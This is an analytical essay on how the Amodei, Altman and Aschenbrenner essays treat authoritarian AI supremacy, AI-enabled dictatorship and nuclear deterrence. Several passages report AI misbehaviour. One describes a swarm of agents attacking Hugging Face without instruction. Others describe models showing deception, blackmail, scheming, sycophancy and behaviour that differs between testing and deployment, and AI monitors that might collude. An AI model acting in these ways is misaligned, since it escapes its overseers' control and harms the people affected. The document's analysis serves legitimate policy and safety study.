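# Authoritarian AI supremacy as a catastrophic risk in the essays of Amodei, Altman and Aschenbrenner

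## The essays, their authors and their terms

Authoritarian AI supremacy is a lead in advanced artificial intelligence large enough for an autocratic state to make its rule permanent at home, dominate other states, or both. Since 2024, three writers from the American AI industry, Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Leopold Aschenbrenner, have warned of it as a catastrophic risk alongside humans losing control of AI. They conclude that democracies should take the lead in AI and keep it.

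### The writers and the texts

Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. He earned a doctorate in biophysics at Princeton and worked at Google Brain. He then became vice-president of research at OpenAI, where he led the development of GPT-2 and GPT-3, and left to start Anthropic. Altman co-founded and runs OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Aschenbrenner is a former OpenAI researcher who now runs an AI investment fund.

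The argument developed over a little more than two years, in these texts:

- June 2024: In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence will decide the military balance and that the United States must reach it first.
- July 2024: Altman, in the Washington Post, presents a choice between "democratic" and "authoritarian" AI, as Ma (2024) reported in *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure ‘democratic AI’ will defeat ‘authoritarian AI’*.
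- October 2024: Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, describes the good that AI could do if all goes well, and proposes that a coalition of democracies should lead it.
- January 2025: Amodei, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, defends American limits on chip sales to China after the Chinese company DeepSeek came close to American models at lower cost.
- February 2025: Altman (2025), in the blog essay *Three Observations*, names mass surveillance by authoritarian governments as the likely alternative to putting AI in individual hands.
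- June 2025: Altman, in *The Gentle Singularity*, wants superintelligence to be cheap and widely available once researchers have made it safe.
- January 2026: Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, goes through five kinds of risk from AI, in what Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) described as a 38-page sequel to the essay of 2024.
- May 2026: Anthropic's *2028* (2026) is a company policy paper with two scenarios, one in which democracies are well ahead and one in which China has caught up.
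- June 2026: Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, proposes laws for an age of fast AI progress, among them compulsory safety tests.
- September 2026: Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calls on the industry to slow the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up.

Six of the ten texts come from Amodei or his company, and the long arguments are his and Aschenbrenner's. Aschenbrenner wrote the one full-length treatment of the military case, while Amodei has revised his body of work over two years. In his October 2024 essay, Amodei wrote that AI-powered authoritarianism "seems too terrible to contemplate" (quoted in the commentary *Amodei’s AI Plan To Democratize China*). Altman has made only a handful of statements on the subject. In the week of his newspaper article, he told Axios (2024) that he wanted a "U.S.-led global coalition", but *Three Observations*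 covers the danger in half a sentence, and *The Gentle Singularity* does not mention China or autocracy.

### What the writers stand to gain

All three have money or a company at stake in the outcome. Michael Froman, interviewing Amodei at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, put to him a cynic's view that Anthropic's talk of a mission was "all marketing". Some evidence supports that view. In its May 2026 paper, Anthropic asks for tighter export controls, action against distillation (training a model on the outputs of a rival's model) and faster adoption of American AI. Each of these would help Anthropic against Chinese competitors, whatever its other effects. Anthropic also supplies the American defence and intelligence services, and Amodei defends this as arming democracies against autocracies.

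The argument that nations are competing over AI is also useful to OpenAI, which wants a great deal of electricity. In September 2025 Altman set out the aim of a factory that produces a gigawatt of new AI infrastructure every week, and said that other countries were building chip plants and power stations much faster than the United States. In his 2024 essay, Aschenbrenner forecast computing clusters costing a trillion dollars and companies worth ten trillion, and his fund now invests in the AI industry.

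Some evidence points the other way, mostly from Amodei. He has asked for the government to have the power to block the release of dangerous models, which would bind Anthropic as well as its rivals, and he has committed the company to giving outside evaluators nearly the same access as employees. He also lists AI companies among those who might abuse AI to seize power, and admits that this is "somewhat awkward" for the head of one. But in the essay that calls for a slowdown, he promises that a coordinated one would not sacrifice "commercial advantage" or the American lead. Safety advocates have had a different complaint. On the day Altman's article appeared, Jason Green-Lowe replied in the Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Responds to Altman's AI Governance Op-Ed* (2024) that Altman was right about cybersecurity and export controls but did not address the full problem.

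An author's stake in the conclusion does not refute the argument. It does justify more caution about claims that only insiders can check, such as how soon the decisive systems will arrive, than about claims that outsiders can test, such as those about Chinese chip output or the history of dictatorships.

### Powerful AI and superintelligence

Amodei dislikes the term AGI (artificial general intelligence) and writes of "powerful AI" instead. He defined it in October 2024 and repeated the definition in January 2026. Powerful AI is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields. It can do anything a person can do at a computer, including giving directions to people and ordering materials, and it can work alone on a task for days or weeks. It has no body, but it can control robots and laboratory equipment. The machines that trained it can run millions of copies, which work separately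 or together, each absorbing information and acting at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei summarizes this as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

The last part of the definition, the copies, matters most for the political argument. Amodei is describing a workforce, and whoever controls the datacenter controls that workforce. He illustrates this by asking the reader to imagine being a national security adviser who has to assess 50 million such geniuses that appear somewhere in the world in about 2027. The adviser's questions include what goals the geniuses have and who owns them.

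Amodei also lists factors that limit how much intelligence can speed up progress: slow experiments, missing data, systems too chaotic to predict, laws and habits, and physics. He used the list to judge how fast powerful AI could improve the five areas his 2024 essay covers, which include health, economic development and governance. The same limits would apply to a state that tried to turn its AI geniuses into weapons. He wrote in 2024 that powerful AI could come as early as 2026, though it might take much longer. In January 2026 he put it at possibly one to two years away, and in June 2026 he expected it if the established trends held for "only a year or two longer".

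Altman and Aschenbrenner use "superintelligence" to mean AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Aschenbrenner imagines billions of automated scientists and engineers, each much smarter than the smartest human scientist. Altman defines the word less precisely. He announced in January 2025 that OpenAI was turning its aim towards "superintelligence in the true sense of the word". He uses "AGI" for a less capable system, one that can handle increasingly complex problems at human level in many fields.

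Amodei's "powerful AI" and Aschenbrenner's "superintelligence" overlap, since a million Nobel-level minds at fifty times human speed would be superhuman as a group even if no single copy were. But the terms are not interchangeable, because powerful AI is a lower level of capability. Aschenbrenner thinks a few months could separate roughly human-level systems from substantially superhuman ones, and that those months could decide a war. A reader can therefore accept his claims about superintelligence without accepting them for powerful AI.

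### Misalignment and loss of control

Altman explains alignment as robustly guaranteeing that AI systems learn and act towards "what we collectively really want over the long-term". His example of misalignment is a social media feed that learns what keeps a person scrolling and exploits it, against that person's longer-term wishes.

Loss of control, in the sense that worries these writers, is the outcome in which AI systems pursue aims their makers did not intend and people can no longer correct or stop them. A social media feed does not qualify, because its owner can change it or switch it off. Loss of control requires both misalignment and enough capability to resist correction. Amodei relies on these two conditions in September 2026 when he discusses an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being told to. The damage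 was small, but he worries that a swarm with the same misalignment and greater capabilities could have done catastrophic damage.

Amodei's vocabulary has shifted a little. In January 2026 he wrote of "autonomy risks". In June 2026 he listed "loss of control of AI systems" as one of four dangers for which he wants compulsory tests, along with cyberattacks, biological weapons and automated AI research that could speed up the others. He rejects the view that misalignment is inevitable, or even probable from first principles, but calls it a real risk with a measurable probability.

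### Existential catastrophe

Philosophers had already defined a class of risk broad enough to include both dictatorship and AI takeover. Nick Bostrom wrote in 2002 that an existential risk is one where a bad outcome would annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord defined it as a risk that threatens the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. He included extinction, an irreversible collapse of civilisation, and an inescapable dystopia, including one that a small group enforces against everyone else's wishes.

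Humanity could therefore survive and still suffer an existential catastrophe. If one regime ruled the world permanently, people would go on being born, but no later generation could choose another way to live, and that loss would be as final as extinction. Someone can accept the definition and still think extinction far worse, because people would at least have a chance of ending a regime that was thought permanent.

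The definition also sets a high bar for how long a tyranny lasts and how much of the world it covers. It excludes a tyranny that falls after seventy years, however horrific, because humanity outlives it. It also excludes one that lasts forever in a single country, because the rest of the world still has a future. Amodei describes a world divided into autocratic blocs, as in Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, where no bloc conquers the others and every population stays captive. That would meet the definition without a single world ruler.

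The writers use the word "existential" loosely. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei applies it to AI that people cannot control, but he also calls it an "existential imperative" to keep the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) from taking the lead. Aschenbrenner is alarmed about dictators, yet he writes at one point that the greatest existential risk from AGI is new means of mass death.

### Neighbouring dangers

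Terrorist misuse of AI is a separate risk from authoritarian supremacy. In Amodei's analogy, a terrorist hires a few members of the country of geniuses as mercenaries to kill as many people as possible, while a dictator owns the whole country and wants to rule. Against bioterrorism he recommends filters on AI models and screening of orders for synthetic genes, and he sees some chance of working with adversaries, since "even dictatorships do not want massive bioterrorist attacks". The Chinese government, which he considers the most likely source of AI-aided tyranny, could thus be a partner against AI-aided bioterrorism. Rogue states fit neither category well. Aschenbrenner fears that North Korea could steal superintelligence and threaten annihilation with AI-designed pathogens, which it could do without leading in AI.

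Ordinary commercial competition with China is harder to separate from authoritarian AI supremacy. Amodei tried to do so in January 2025, just after DeepSeek's release had knocked about 17 per cent off Nvidia's share price. He set aside whether DeepSeek threatened companies like his own, described its staff as smart and curious researchers, and objected only that they answer to an authoritarian government. In a footnote he added that the aim was not to deny China the benefits of AI in science and medicine but to prevent "military dominance". In its paper of May 2026, Anthropic separates the two less clearly. It treats worldwide distribution of AI products as one of four fronts in the contest, because it argues that cheap, subsidised Chinese AI could give the CCP advantages that outweigh having weaker models. That may be so, but the argument makes market share a security question, and Anthropic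 itself loses revenue when a Chinese model undercuts Claude on price. Such a model becomes part of authoritarian AI supremacy only if its sales help a government to tighten its control at home or to coerce other states.

Authoritarian AI supremacy is one form of concentration of power. Amodei fears the CCP most, followed by democracies that are competitive in AI, undemocratic countries that host large datacenters, and AI companies. By June 2026 he was warning of a surprise seizure of power by "a range of dangerous actors". Altman wants superintelligence not to be too concentrated with "any person, company, or country", which includes the United States and OpenAI.

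The distinction matters in practice because a remedy for the narrow danger can worsen the wider one. A coalition of democracies with a commanding lead would keep an autocracy from getting ahead, but it would also hold more power than any group of governments before it. Aschenbrenner, who wants that lead more openly than the other two, writes that it will be difficult "for anyone" to resist the temptation to use what superintelligence gives them.

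## Could AI make a dictatorship permanent?

No dictator has been able to rule alone. Somebody has to watch the neighbours, make the arrests and fire on the crowd, and any of those people can refuse. Amodei, Aschenbrenner and Anthropic all build the domestic half of their warning on this dependence. In steps, the argument runs:

1. A dictator stays in power only while enough police, soldiers and officials carry out orders.
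2. Those people can refuse, defect to a rival or join a revolt, which limits what a dictator can demand and how long the regime lasts.
3. Powerful AI could do their work and would not refuse.
4. The usual ways in which dictatorships end would then disappear, and the regime could last indefinitely.

Dictatorships rely on people to enforce their orders, and Anthropic cautiously writes that powerful AI "may remove that dependency". Amodei is firmer, arguing that people have limits to how inhumane they are willing to be and that an autocracy run on AI would not. This doesn't establish that such a regime would be permanent, because a regime can be very hard to overthrow and still fall one day.

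### What AI would replace

One of the four tools Amodei describes is fully autonomous weapons, which would replace soldiers and riot police. He imagines millions or billions of armed drones, each run by powerful AI and coordinated by a stronger one, that could defeat a foreign army and follow every citizen. Revolutions have often depended on troops refusing to shoot, which could not happen if such weapons replaced them.

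AI surveillance would replace informers and the officials who read their reports. A state can already record far more conversation than its staff could listen to. Amodei thinks powerful AI could break into almost any computer, read all the world's electronic communications and list everyone who disagrees with the government, including people who have never said so openly. The police could then act against disloyal people before they had found one another.

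The propaganda tool would do the work of party lecturers and newspaper editors. Amodei describes a personal AI agent that learns about its user over years and gradually shapes the user's opinions, and he thinks it could essentially brainwash many people, perhaps most. He cites "AI psychosis" and "AI girlfriends", which show that chatbots can strongly influence some of the people who seek them out. That is weak evidence of how a whole population would respond to a chatbot it knows its government supplies.

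A ruler would make plans with an AI strategic adviser, which Amodei calls a "virtual Bismarck", instead of with ministers and generals. The adviser would also direct the other three tools. Within his own country, its main value to a dictator might be that he could confide in fewer people.

Aschenbrenner is more concerned with who controls the AI. In *Situational Awareness*, under the heading "The authoritarian peril", he describes a single leader commanding millions of robotic police and a robotic army, all programmed to be perfectly obedient, so that neither a coup nor a popular revolt could succeed. AIs loyal to the dictator would assess each citizen for dissent with "near-perfect lie detection". This would probably be most useful within the regime's leadership, where it could expose generals who had only begun to discuss a coup. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a profile by the careers-advice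 charity 80,000 Hours, similarly argues that a regime could use lie detection to avoid hiring, or to remove, anyone who is not a true believer.

But much depends on what "near-perfect" means. A test that wrongly flags 1 per cent of loyal people would accuse ten million of them in a population of a billion. A government that rules by terror might accept that, but it would harm one that needs competent and willing engineers.

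Aschenbrenner fears a permanent dictatorship partly for an unusual reason. He does not know which values are right, so he believes in democracy as a system that experiments, competes and corrects its mistakes. He writes that his worry is not just that "our values are better". On this view, the worst thing about such a dictatorship is its permanence. Even a kind dictator would be a disaster if he could never be replaced, because his errors would be permanent too. The reasoning applies equally to a lock-in by Americans, and Aschenbrenner seems to accept this when he hopes that radically different values will flourish side by side.

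### Caplan and the problem of heirs

The economist Bryan Caplan examined the question long before current AI in "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). He writes about totalitarianism, a narrower category than dictatorship. A totalitarian regime tries to remake human nature, which requires an all-embracing ideology, a single party, police terror and control of the media, the army and the economy. Caplan estimates that more than 100 million civilians died under such governments in the twentieth century.

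The main totalitarian regimes were short-lived, and Caplan asks whether this was inherent to totalitarianism or an accident. Foreign armies destroyed Nazi Germany. In *What the Future Holds*, Caplan writes that the terror in the Soviet Union and China eased after the founder-figure died. The Soviet leadership killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin, and Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese resume fairly normal lives after Mao. Succession was the weak point because, according to 80,000 Hours, news from freer countries showed the new leaders another way to govern and gave them a reason to try it.

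A regime could try to raise its future leaders in ignorance of the outside world, but then it would fall dangerously behind its rivals. Caplan calls this the totalitarian dilemma. Because of it, he warns against technology that helps to solve the problem of succession and against movement towards world government, which would leave no freer country to compare with. Surveillance, behavioural engineering and longer lives for leaders could all help a regime to last.

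The argument from human enforcers doesn't account for Caplan's mechanism. Khrushchev led the campaign against Stalin's legacy as the Soviet leader, so a perfectly obedient robotic police force would have obeyed him too. Replacing human enforcers with robots protects a ruler from the people below him, but it doesn't make his successor share his aims.

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022) that an institution run by AGI could pursue its aims for millions of years, and perhaps for trillions. Human institutions drift because their members die, forget and reinterpret what the founders wanted. An AGI's goals, however, are data, and computers can copy data exactly, store it in many places and repair any copy that differs from the rest. The institution could consult an unaltered record of its founding values whenever it met a new case, and it would need no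 heirs. It would also need the backing of most of the world's economic and military power, so that no outsider could destroy it. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman claim only that technology could make this feasible, and don't estimate how likely it is.

In a 2008 post on the blog Econlib, Caplan gave a 5 per cent probability that a world totalitarian government will emerge within the next thousand years and last for a thousand years or more, though he admitted that the figure involved guesswork. 80,000 Hours think the risk of a perpetual regime is much lower, because most long-lasting totalitarian states would eventually end.

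Even a small annual risk of collapse makes a regime unlikely to last for many centuries. If a regime has a constant probability *p* of falling in any year, its chance of surviving *n* years is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With an annual risk of 1 per cent, which is very low by historical standards, it has about a 37 per cent chance of lasting a century and about one chance in 23,000 of lasting a millennium. To have an even chance of lasting a millennium, it would need an annual risk of about 0.07 per cent. AI tools that made revolt ten times less likely would be terrible for the people living under the regime, but it might still fall eventually. The lock-in argument therefore depends on removing nearly every cause of collapse, including quarrels among leaders, bad decisions and defeat abroad.

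### AI and protest in China

China has used AI for political control long enough for economists to measure some of the effects. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) combined records of local unrest, police purchases of facial-recognition AI and the software the suppliers later produced. According to ScienceBlog, the data covered 9,267 episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020 and nearly three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019.

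Local police bought more facial-recognition AI after unrest, with most of the increase in the following quarter. They also bought more high-resolution cameras for it. Richer or faster-growing places might have had both more protest and more AI, so Beraja and colleagues also estimated the effect using the weather, which affects whether people protest but is outside police control. The results were similar.

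To test whether the purchases worked, the economists looked at what happened when the weather favoured protest. Unrest rose less in prefectures (the administrative level below the province) whose police had already acquired more AI. AI that other government departments had bought made no such difference, which suggests that policing limited the unrest, rather than a general effect of being a modern, well-equipped city.

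Police agencies that had bought more AI later hired fewer staff and shifted towards skilled desk jobs. This partly replaces human enforcers, but it leaves a smaller and better-qualified group in charge of the system.

The arrangement also led to new technology. Two years after its first politically motivated contract, a supplier was producing about ten more software products than before, an increase of 48.6 per cent, and some were for ordinary commercial customers. Such firms also became three times as likely to start exporting. Anthropic's concern that China sells the tools of repression to other autocrats therefore has some economic logic, although the export figures cover the firms' software in general.

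The study shows that a fairly simple form of AI already helps an autocracy contain protest. But the unrest data come from news reports, so a police force that got better at keeping protests out of the news would also look more successful. The study also measures the amount of local protest, which is only indirect evidence of whether a regime will survive. Beraja and colleagues themselves warn against concluding that China's stability has so far rested mainly on AI.

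### Bad news and rivals at court

Dictators are often badly informed. Caplan's example is Stalin, who ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade. One cause was that so much depended on one man's quirks. Another, Caplan writes, was that people in totalitarian regimes are afraid to pass on bad news, because warning of a disaster comes close to dissent. Such mistakes can weaken or end a regime, and AI might reduce them.

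Whether AI could make a dictatorship permanent depends on what the ruler needs to know. AI can help him find out who opposes him. The political scientist Xu Xu studied digital surveillance across Chinese counties in *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (2021). His theory is that a dictator who cannot tell opponents from supporters has to buy off everyone, while one who can tell them apart may arrest the opponents and spend less on the rest. As the theory predicts, arrests of political activists rose and the provision of public goods fell after surveillance systems arrived.

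It is less clear that AI would help a dictator see when his own policies are failing. A system that learns from officials' reports will miss whatever the officials were too frightened to write down. Amodei lists sycophancy among the faults that AI models have already shown, and flattering advisers have long been a danger to dictators. A much more capable system might detect false reports by comparing them with satellite images or electricity use. But the dictator would still have to want to hear the answer, and he would decide how the system is trained.

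The greatest danger to most dictators comes from their own colleagues. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), Milan Svolik examined the 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Coups accounted for about two-thirds of the cases and popular uprisings for about a tenth. Most of the argument about drones and facial recognition concerns uprisings. To stop coups, a dictator would need AI that watches the elite and that no member of the elite can take over. Aschenbrenner's single obedient chain of command is therefore more important to the argument for permanent dictatorship than the number of robots he describes. A successful coup would also give the next ruler the same AI systems, so AI could entrench dictatorship even if individual dictators kept falling.

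### Could an autocrat trust the AI that guards him?

AI police would be perfectly obedient only if someone knew how to make AI obey, and Amodei denies that anyone can do this reliably. His essay warning of AI-enabled tyranny also describes AI systems as unpredictable and hard to control, citing deception, blackmail and scheming. He adds that dangerous behaviour might not appear in testing, because models can act differently in different circumstances. Aschenbrenner expects new technical problems in controlling superhuman systems. A dictator who replaced his human guards with such a system would have no one to protect him if it acted against him.

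The same AI therefore cannot produce both a permanent dictatorship and a loss of control at once. The dictator may be safe if it reliably obeys him, but otherwise he risks losing control of it along with everyone else. An AI could also obey well enough for a ruler to depend on it for years and then fail, which would be a catastrophe of some kind but not a permanent dictatorship.

Even a fully obedient AI has to obey a particular person. Very few dictators could inspect a model's training themselves, so they would rely on engineers, who might secretly make the model loyal to themselves or to a rival. The power to refuse orders would pass from hundreds of thousands of soldiers to perhaps a few hundred engineers. A group that small is easier to watch, pay and threaten, but each member could do far more damage than a soldier who refuses to fight.

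A ruler might respond by setting several AI systems to watch one another, as rulers have done with armies and palace guards. This would help if a single system turned against the ruler, but it would help less if the systems were trained by the same methods and shared the same faults, or if they cooperated.

The difficulty of controlling AI may not deter autocrats from using it. Human guards are unreliable too, and a dictator who fears his generals may well prefer a machine he only partly understands. That difficulty is a strong reason to doubt that AI would guarantee a permanent dictatorship, but a much weaker reason to doubt that it could automate repression for many years.

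### A dictatorship that stays at home

Aschenbrenner concedes that a Chinese government with superintelligence might make itself impossible to overthrow and leave other countries alone, although he thinks the history of such regimes gives little reason to count on such restraint. More than a billion people could then lose any chance of choosing their government, though this would not be an existential catastrophe by Ord's definition.

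It would also be less stable than a worldwide regime. Freer countries would still exist, and the next generation of leaders would hear about them, so Caplan's dilemma would still apply. AI might weaken that dilemma, for instance by letting a closed country invent what it once had to learn from abroad. But the regime would not command most of the world's power, so it would not meet the condition that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman set for lock-in.

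A government can use AI to repress its own citizens without being ahead of the United States. It needs enough systems that are good enough to watch them, as Chinese police forces showed with facial recognition in the 2010s. Amodei writes that AI-enabled totalitarianism may be the default outcome within China. An American lead might deter conquest without preventing that outcome. Limits on chip sales could reduce the scale of automated repression, or delay it, until China could make enough chips of its own. Amodei also hopes that a dominant coalition of democracies could limit such abuses from outside, which would mean interfering in a country that had attacked nobody.

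### Several permanent dictatorships

Amodei fears a world of rival autocratic blocs. A balance of power would protect these governments from one another but would not protect their subjects, who would have no powerful AI of their own. Ord is less sure that technology favours the state. 80,000 Hours quotes him as saying that the internet and encrypted messages have also given rebels new tools, and that the two sides may stay in balance. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, might add to those tools. Amodei would reply that a dissident with one copy of a model faces a government that has millions of copies and controls the datacentres.

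If every bloc were autocratic, a dictator's heir who looked abroad would see only other autocracies, so one of the main causes of past liberalization would be gone. Caplan's argument suggests that such a world could be nearly as stable as a single world government.

Rivalry between blocs would remain, though, and would make each dictatorship less likely to last. Each bloc would have reasons to sabotage its neighbours' AI, recruit their engineers and encourage plots against their rulers, and a ruler who received only flattering reports could lose a war. In *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, the three superstates avoid defeat because their endless war is useful to all of them and none can win it. Real blocs with fast-improving AI might not stay so evenly matched. But a ruler's defeat would do little for his subjects if the victor took over his drones and files.

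## Could a lead in AI let one state dominate the rest?

Aschenbrenner and Amodei both think AI could give a state a decisive advantage, meaning a lead large enough to defeat or coerce every rival, including nuclear powers. AI would speed up military research, turning a lead of a year or two in AI into a lead of decades in weapons. The leading state would also use its AI to build better AI and pull further ahead. Its new weapons might then defeat a rival's nuclear forces, and an autocracy with that advantage would use it against other countries.

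Any of these steps could fail without the others failing. A state with far better weapons might still not dare to attack a nuclear power, and a state able to conquer its neighbours might not want to.

### The Gulf War comparison

Aschenbrenner's main evidence that a technological lead can decide a war is the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq, he writes in *Situational Awareness*, had the world's fourth-largest army, and the American-led coalition barely matched it in troops, tanks and artillery. The Iraqis had also had time to dig in, so an attacker would normally have needed three to five times as many soldiers. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours. It had 292 dead and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq had 20,000 to 50,000 dead and lost more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner attributes this to a technological lead of 20 to 30 years, including guided weapons, early stealth aircraft, and tank sights that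 worked at night and in dust storms.

Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as the US-led coalition's technological lead over Iraq in 1991, because he expects AI to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. At ten times the normal pace, a two- or three-year lead in AI becomes 20 to 30 years of weapons technology, about the lead the coalition had. A three-month lead becomes only two and a half years. So when Aschenbrenner says that even a few months could be decisive, he relies instead on hacking that shuts down an enemy's forces, drone swarms that threaten every opposing leader, and new biological weapons.

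The Gulf War shows that a technological lead of a few decades can overwhelm a large army, but the coalition had other advantages too. Its aircraft had bombed the Iraqis for more than five weeks before the ground attack, and the political scientist Stephen Biddle argued in "Victory Misunderstood" (1996) that the losses were so one-sided because skilled troops used the new technology to exploit Iraqi mistakes. Iraq also had no nuclear weapons to deter an attack, and even after its defeat Saddam Hussein stayed in power for another 12 years. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, pointed out in an interview with 80,000 Hours that the United States lost the wars in Vietnam and against the Taliban despite being technologically dominant in both.

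The comparison with the Gulf War also assumes that armies could turn AI research into fielded weapons almost as fast as AI produced it. In 1991 the coalition already had the tanks and aircraft, and crews who had trained on them. A state two years ahead in AI would start with designs, which it would have to test and manufacture in quantity. Aschenbrenner expects robot factories to multiply and produce billions of drones, though he admits that many frictions could slow this down. The Gulf War is evidence of what a 30-year lead in fielded weapons can do, but it doesn't show how quickly AI could create one.

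Amodei made a much larger claim in June 2026. He imagines a country of 100 million AI geniuses that assigns 10 million each to military strategy, drone manufacture, weapons research and intelligence. He writes that its advantage over a state three years behind in AI could be like that of Second World War Marines over medieval swordsmen. Those armies are more than four centuries apart, so military technology would have to advance over a hundred times faster than normal during those three years, compared with about ten times in Aschenbrenner's account. Amodei presents this only as a possibility, and he doesn't explain how the geniuses would get the factories, steel and explosives that gave the Marines their advantage.

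### A lead that feeds itself

Amodei expects a small lead to become a large one mainly because each generation of AI can help design and train the next. In January 2026 he called the danger a "runaway advantage", in which the leader keeps increasing its lead and becomes hard to catch.

A lead of the same length can become more valuable when AI progress speeds up. Suppose two countries follow the same path, one a year behind the other, and AI capability doubles every year. The leader's AI is then twice as capable. If AI researchers shorten the doubling time to a month, then after a year at that pace the leader is twelve doublings ahead, a factor of about 4,000. The follower would still reach the same point a year later. The lead would lengthen only if the follower lacked something the leader had at that stage, such as enough chips, or if the leader used the year to hold the follower back.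 If the follower stole the leader's methods, the lead would shrink.

There is evidence that the loop has begun, but much less evidence of how strong it is. Amodei wrote in January that AI was producing much of Anthropic's code, was substantially accelerating the company's work, and might be one or two years from building its successor autonomously. In June he wrote that AI was producing most of the code at the major AI companies. These are a company's reports about its own industry, and they measure code rather than the speed of research. Amodei also notes that writing all the code is very different from doing a software engineer's whole job. Researchers need computing power to run their experiments too, which faster coding doesn't supply.

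A different objection is that inventions change the balance of power only once people learn to use them, which usually takes a long time. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in "AI as Normal Technology" (2025) that AI will take decades to transform society, because organisations change slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that technologies such as electricity favour the countries that spread them most widely through their economies, which are not always those that developed them first. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, told the OpenAI researchers Pruet, Makanju and colleagues that AI's military impact depends mainly on how well armed forces integrate it (*AI and International Security*, 2026).

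The reply is that AI research may be an exception, because it takes place inside a few companies that already use AI heavily. The loop could therefore run for some time before armies or factories had to change. The leader could then use much better AI to plan the factories and train the soldiers. This is a good argument about AI capability but a weaker one about weapons, because weapons have to work outside a datacentre and generals have to trust them.

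Slow adoption can also harm the country that is behind. Pruet and colleagues illustrate this with a scenario, not a forecast, in which AI makes progress in undersea sensing ten times faster by 2030. By 2040 the field would have made a century's worth of progress, and the last of twelve planned American Columbia-class submarines would not yet have had its first deployment. A navy that takes decades to replace its submarines could be left vulnerable if someone else learned to find them in ten years.

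### Could AI defeat nuclear deterrence?

A nuclear power deters attack through its ability to retaliate after one, which strategists call a second-strike capability. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence would probably let a state destroy a rival's nuclear forces before they could be used. Amodei is less certain, but thinks the stakes are too high to rely on deterrence.

Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, examined the question in Foreign Affairs in 2025 and at greater length in the 80,000 Hours interview. They describe three ways an attacker could defeat a second strike: destroy every one of the victim's weapons first, block the order to retaliate, or shoot down whatever the victim launched. They doubt that AI will make any of these reliable.

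Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. Radar barely works under water, so navies mostly listen for them, and modern submarines are so quiet that they have occasionally collided. AI could combine faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors that pick up steel hulls, and satellite radar that might detect a wake. But the ocean is vast and noisy, and the submarines' owner could jam the sensors or play recordings of submarines. Still, from the 1960s to the 1980s the US Navy was fairly good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean.

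Russia and China also carry nuclear missiles on trucks. AI has a better chance of finding these, because the United States already collects more data than its analysts can process. But the trucks' owners can cheaply cover roads with netting, build dummy launchers or drive the real ones faster. These measures don't require powerful AI, so they are an exception to Amodei's argument that countering the tools of AI-powered autocracy will require comparably powerful AI. His argument may hold for drones and hacking.

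The attacker also has to find everything at once. If it had an independent 99 per cent chance of destroying each of 10 submarines and 100 mobile launchers, its chance of destroying all 110 would be 0.99¹¹⁰, or about one in three. A single surviving submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads. In reality the chances would not be independent, because a method that found one submarine might find them all, but a flaw in the method could also spare them all. Nobody could test the whole attack beforehand.

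Missile defence could protect an attacker that failed to destroy a few of its rival's weapons. Aschenbrenner cites an Iranian attack on Israel with 300 missiles, of which the defenders intercepted 99 per cent. But the other three could have destroyed three cities if they had carried nuclear warheads. Intercontinental missiles are also harder to stop, since they travel at about 20 times the speed of sound and can release decoys. AI could help to tell decoys from warheads, but it would have to learn from data that rivals have strong reasons to hide or falsify. Even perfect missile defence would not stop a nuclear torpedo, which Russia is developing, or a bomb already smuggled into the country.

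Winter-Levy thinks cyberattack is the most plausible route and the hardest to assess. Amodei worries about an attack on the satellites that detect launches. This might delay retaliation long enough for the attacker to destroy more weapons. But American nuclear command alone uses more than 150 systems, and some countries have bunkers 700 metres underground. Destroying the leadership might not prevent retaliation either. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister that may order retaliation, and the Soviet Union built a system called Dead Hand to launch it automatically.

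Amodei also suggests that AI could influence the people who operate nuclear weapons, though he doesn't describe how. Submarine crews would be difficult targets because they can stay submerged for months. An attacker would have to persuade enough of them before they sailed, and wouldn't know whether this had worked until someone gave the order to fire. Deceiving political leaders in a crisis seems easier, but it might only delay their decision.

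The political scientist James Fearon also expects deterrence to survive. He argues in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a RAND collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), that even a state with a huge economic and conventional advantage could not safely invade a well-prepared nuclear power. RAND researcher Edward Geist thinks AI could strengthen deterrence by making military deception more effective, according to Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*. But Jim Mitre, also of RAND, told the US Senate that AGI might suddenly produce a "decisive wonder weapon", The Washington Times (2025) reported.

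### Cheaper weapons and faster change

In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) makes a more detailed case than Amodei or Aschenbrenner that deterrence could fail. He argues that a disarming strike has always been too expensive rather than physically impossible. He thinks that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of military hardware tenfold for the leading country. That country could then afford a dense network of satellites to look for submarines, underwater drones to follow them, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit.

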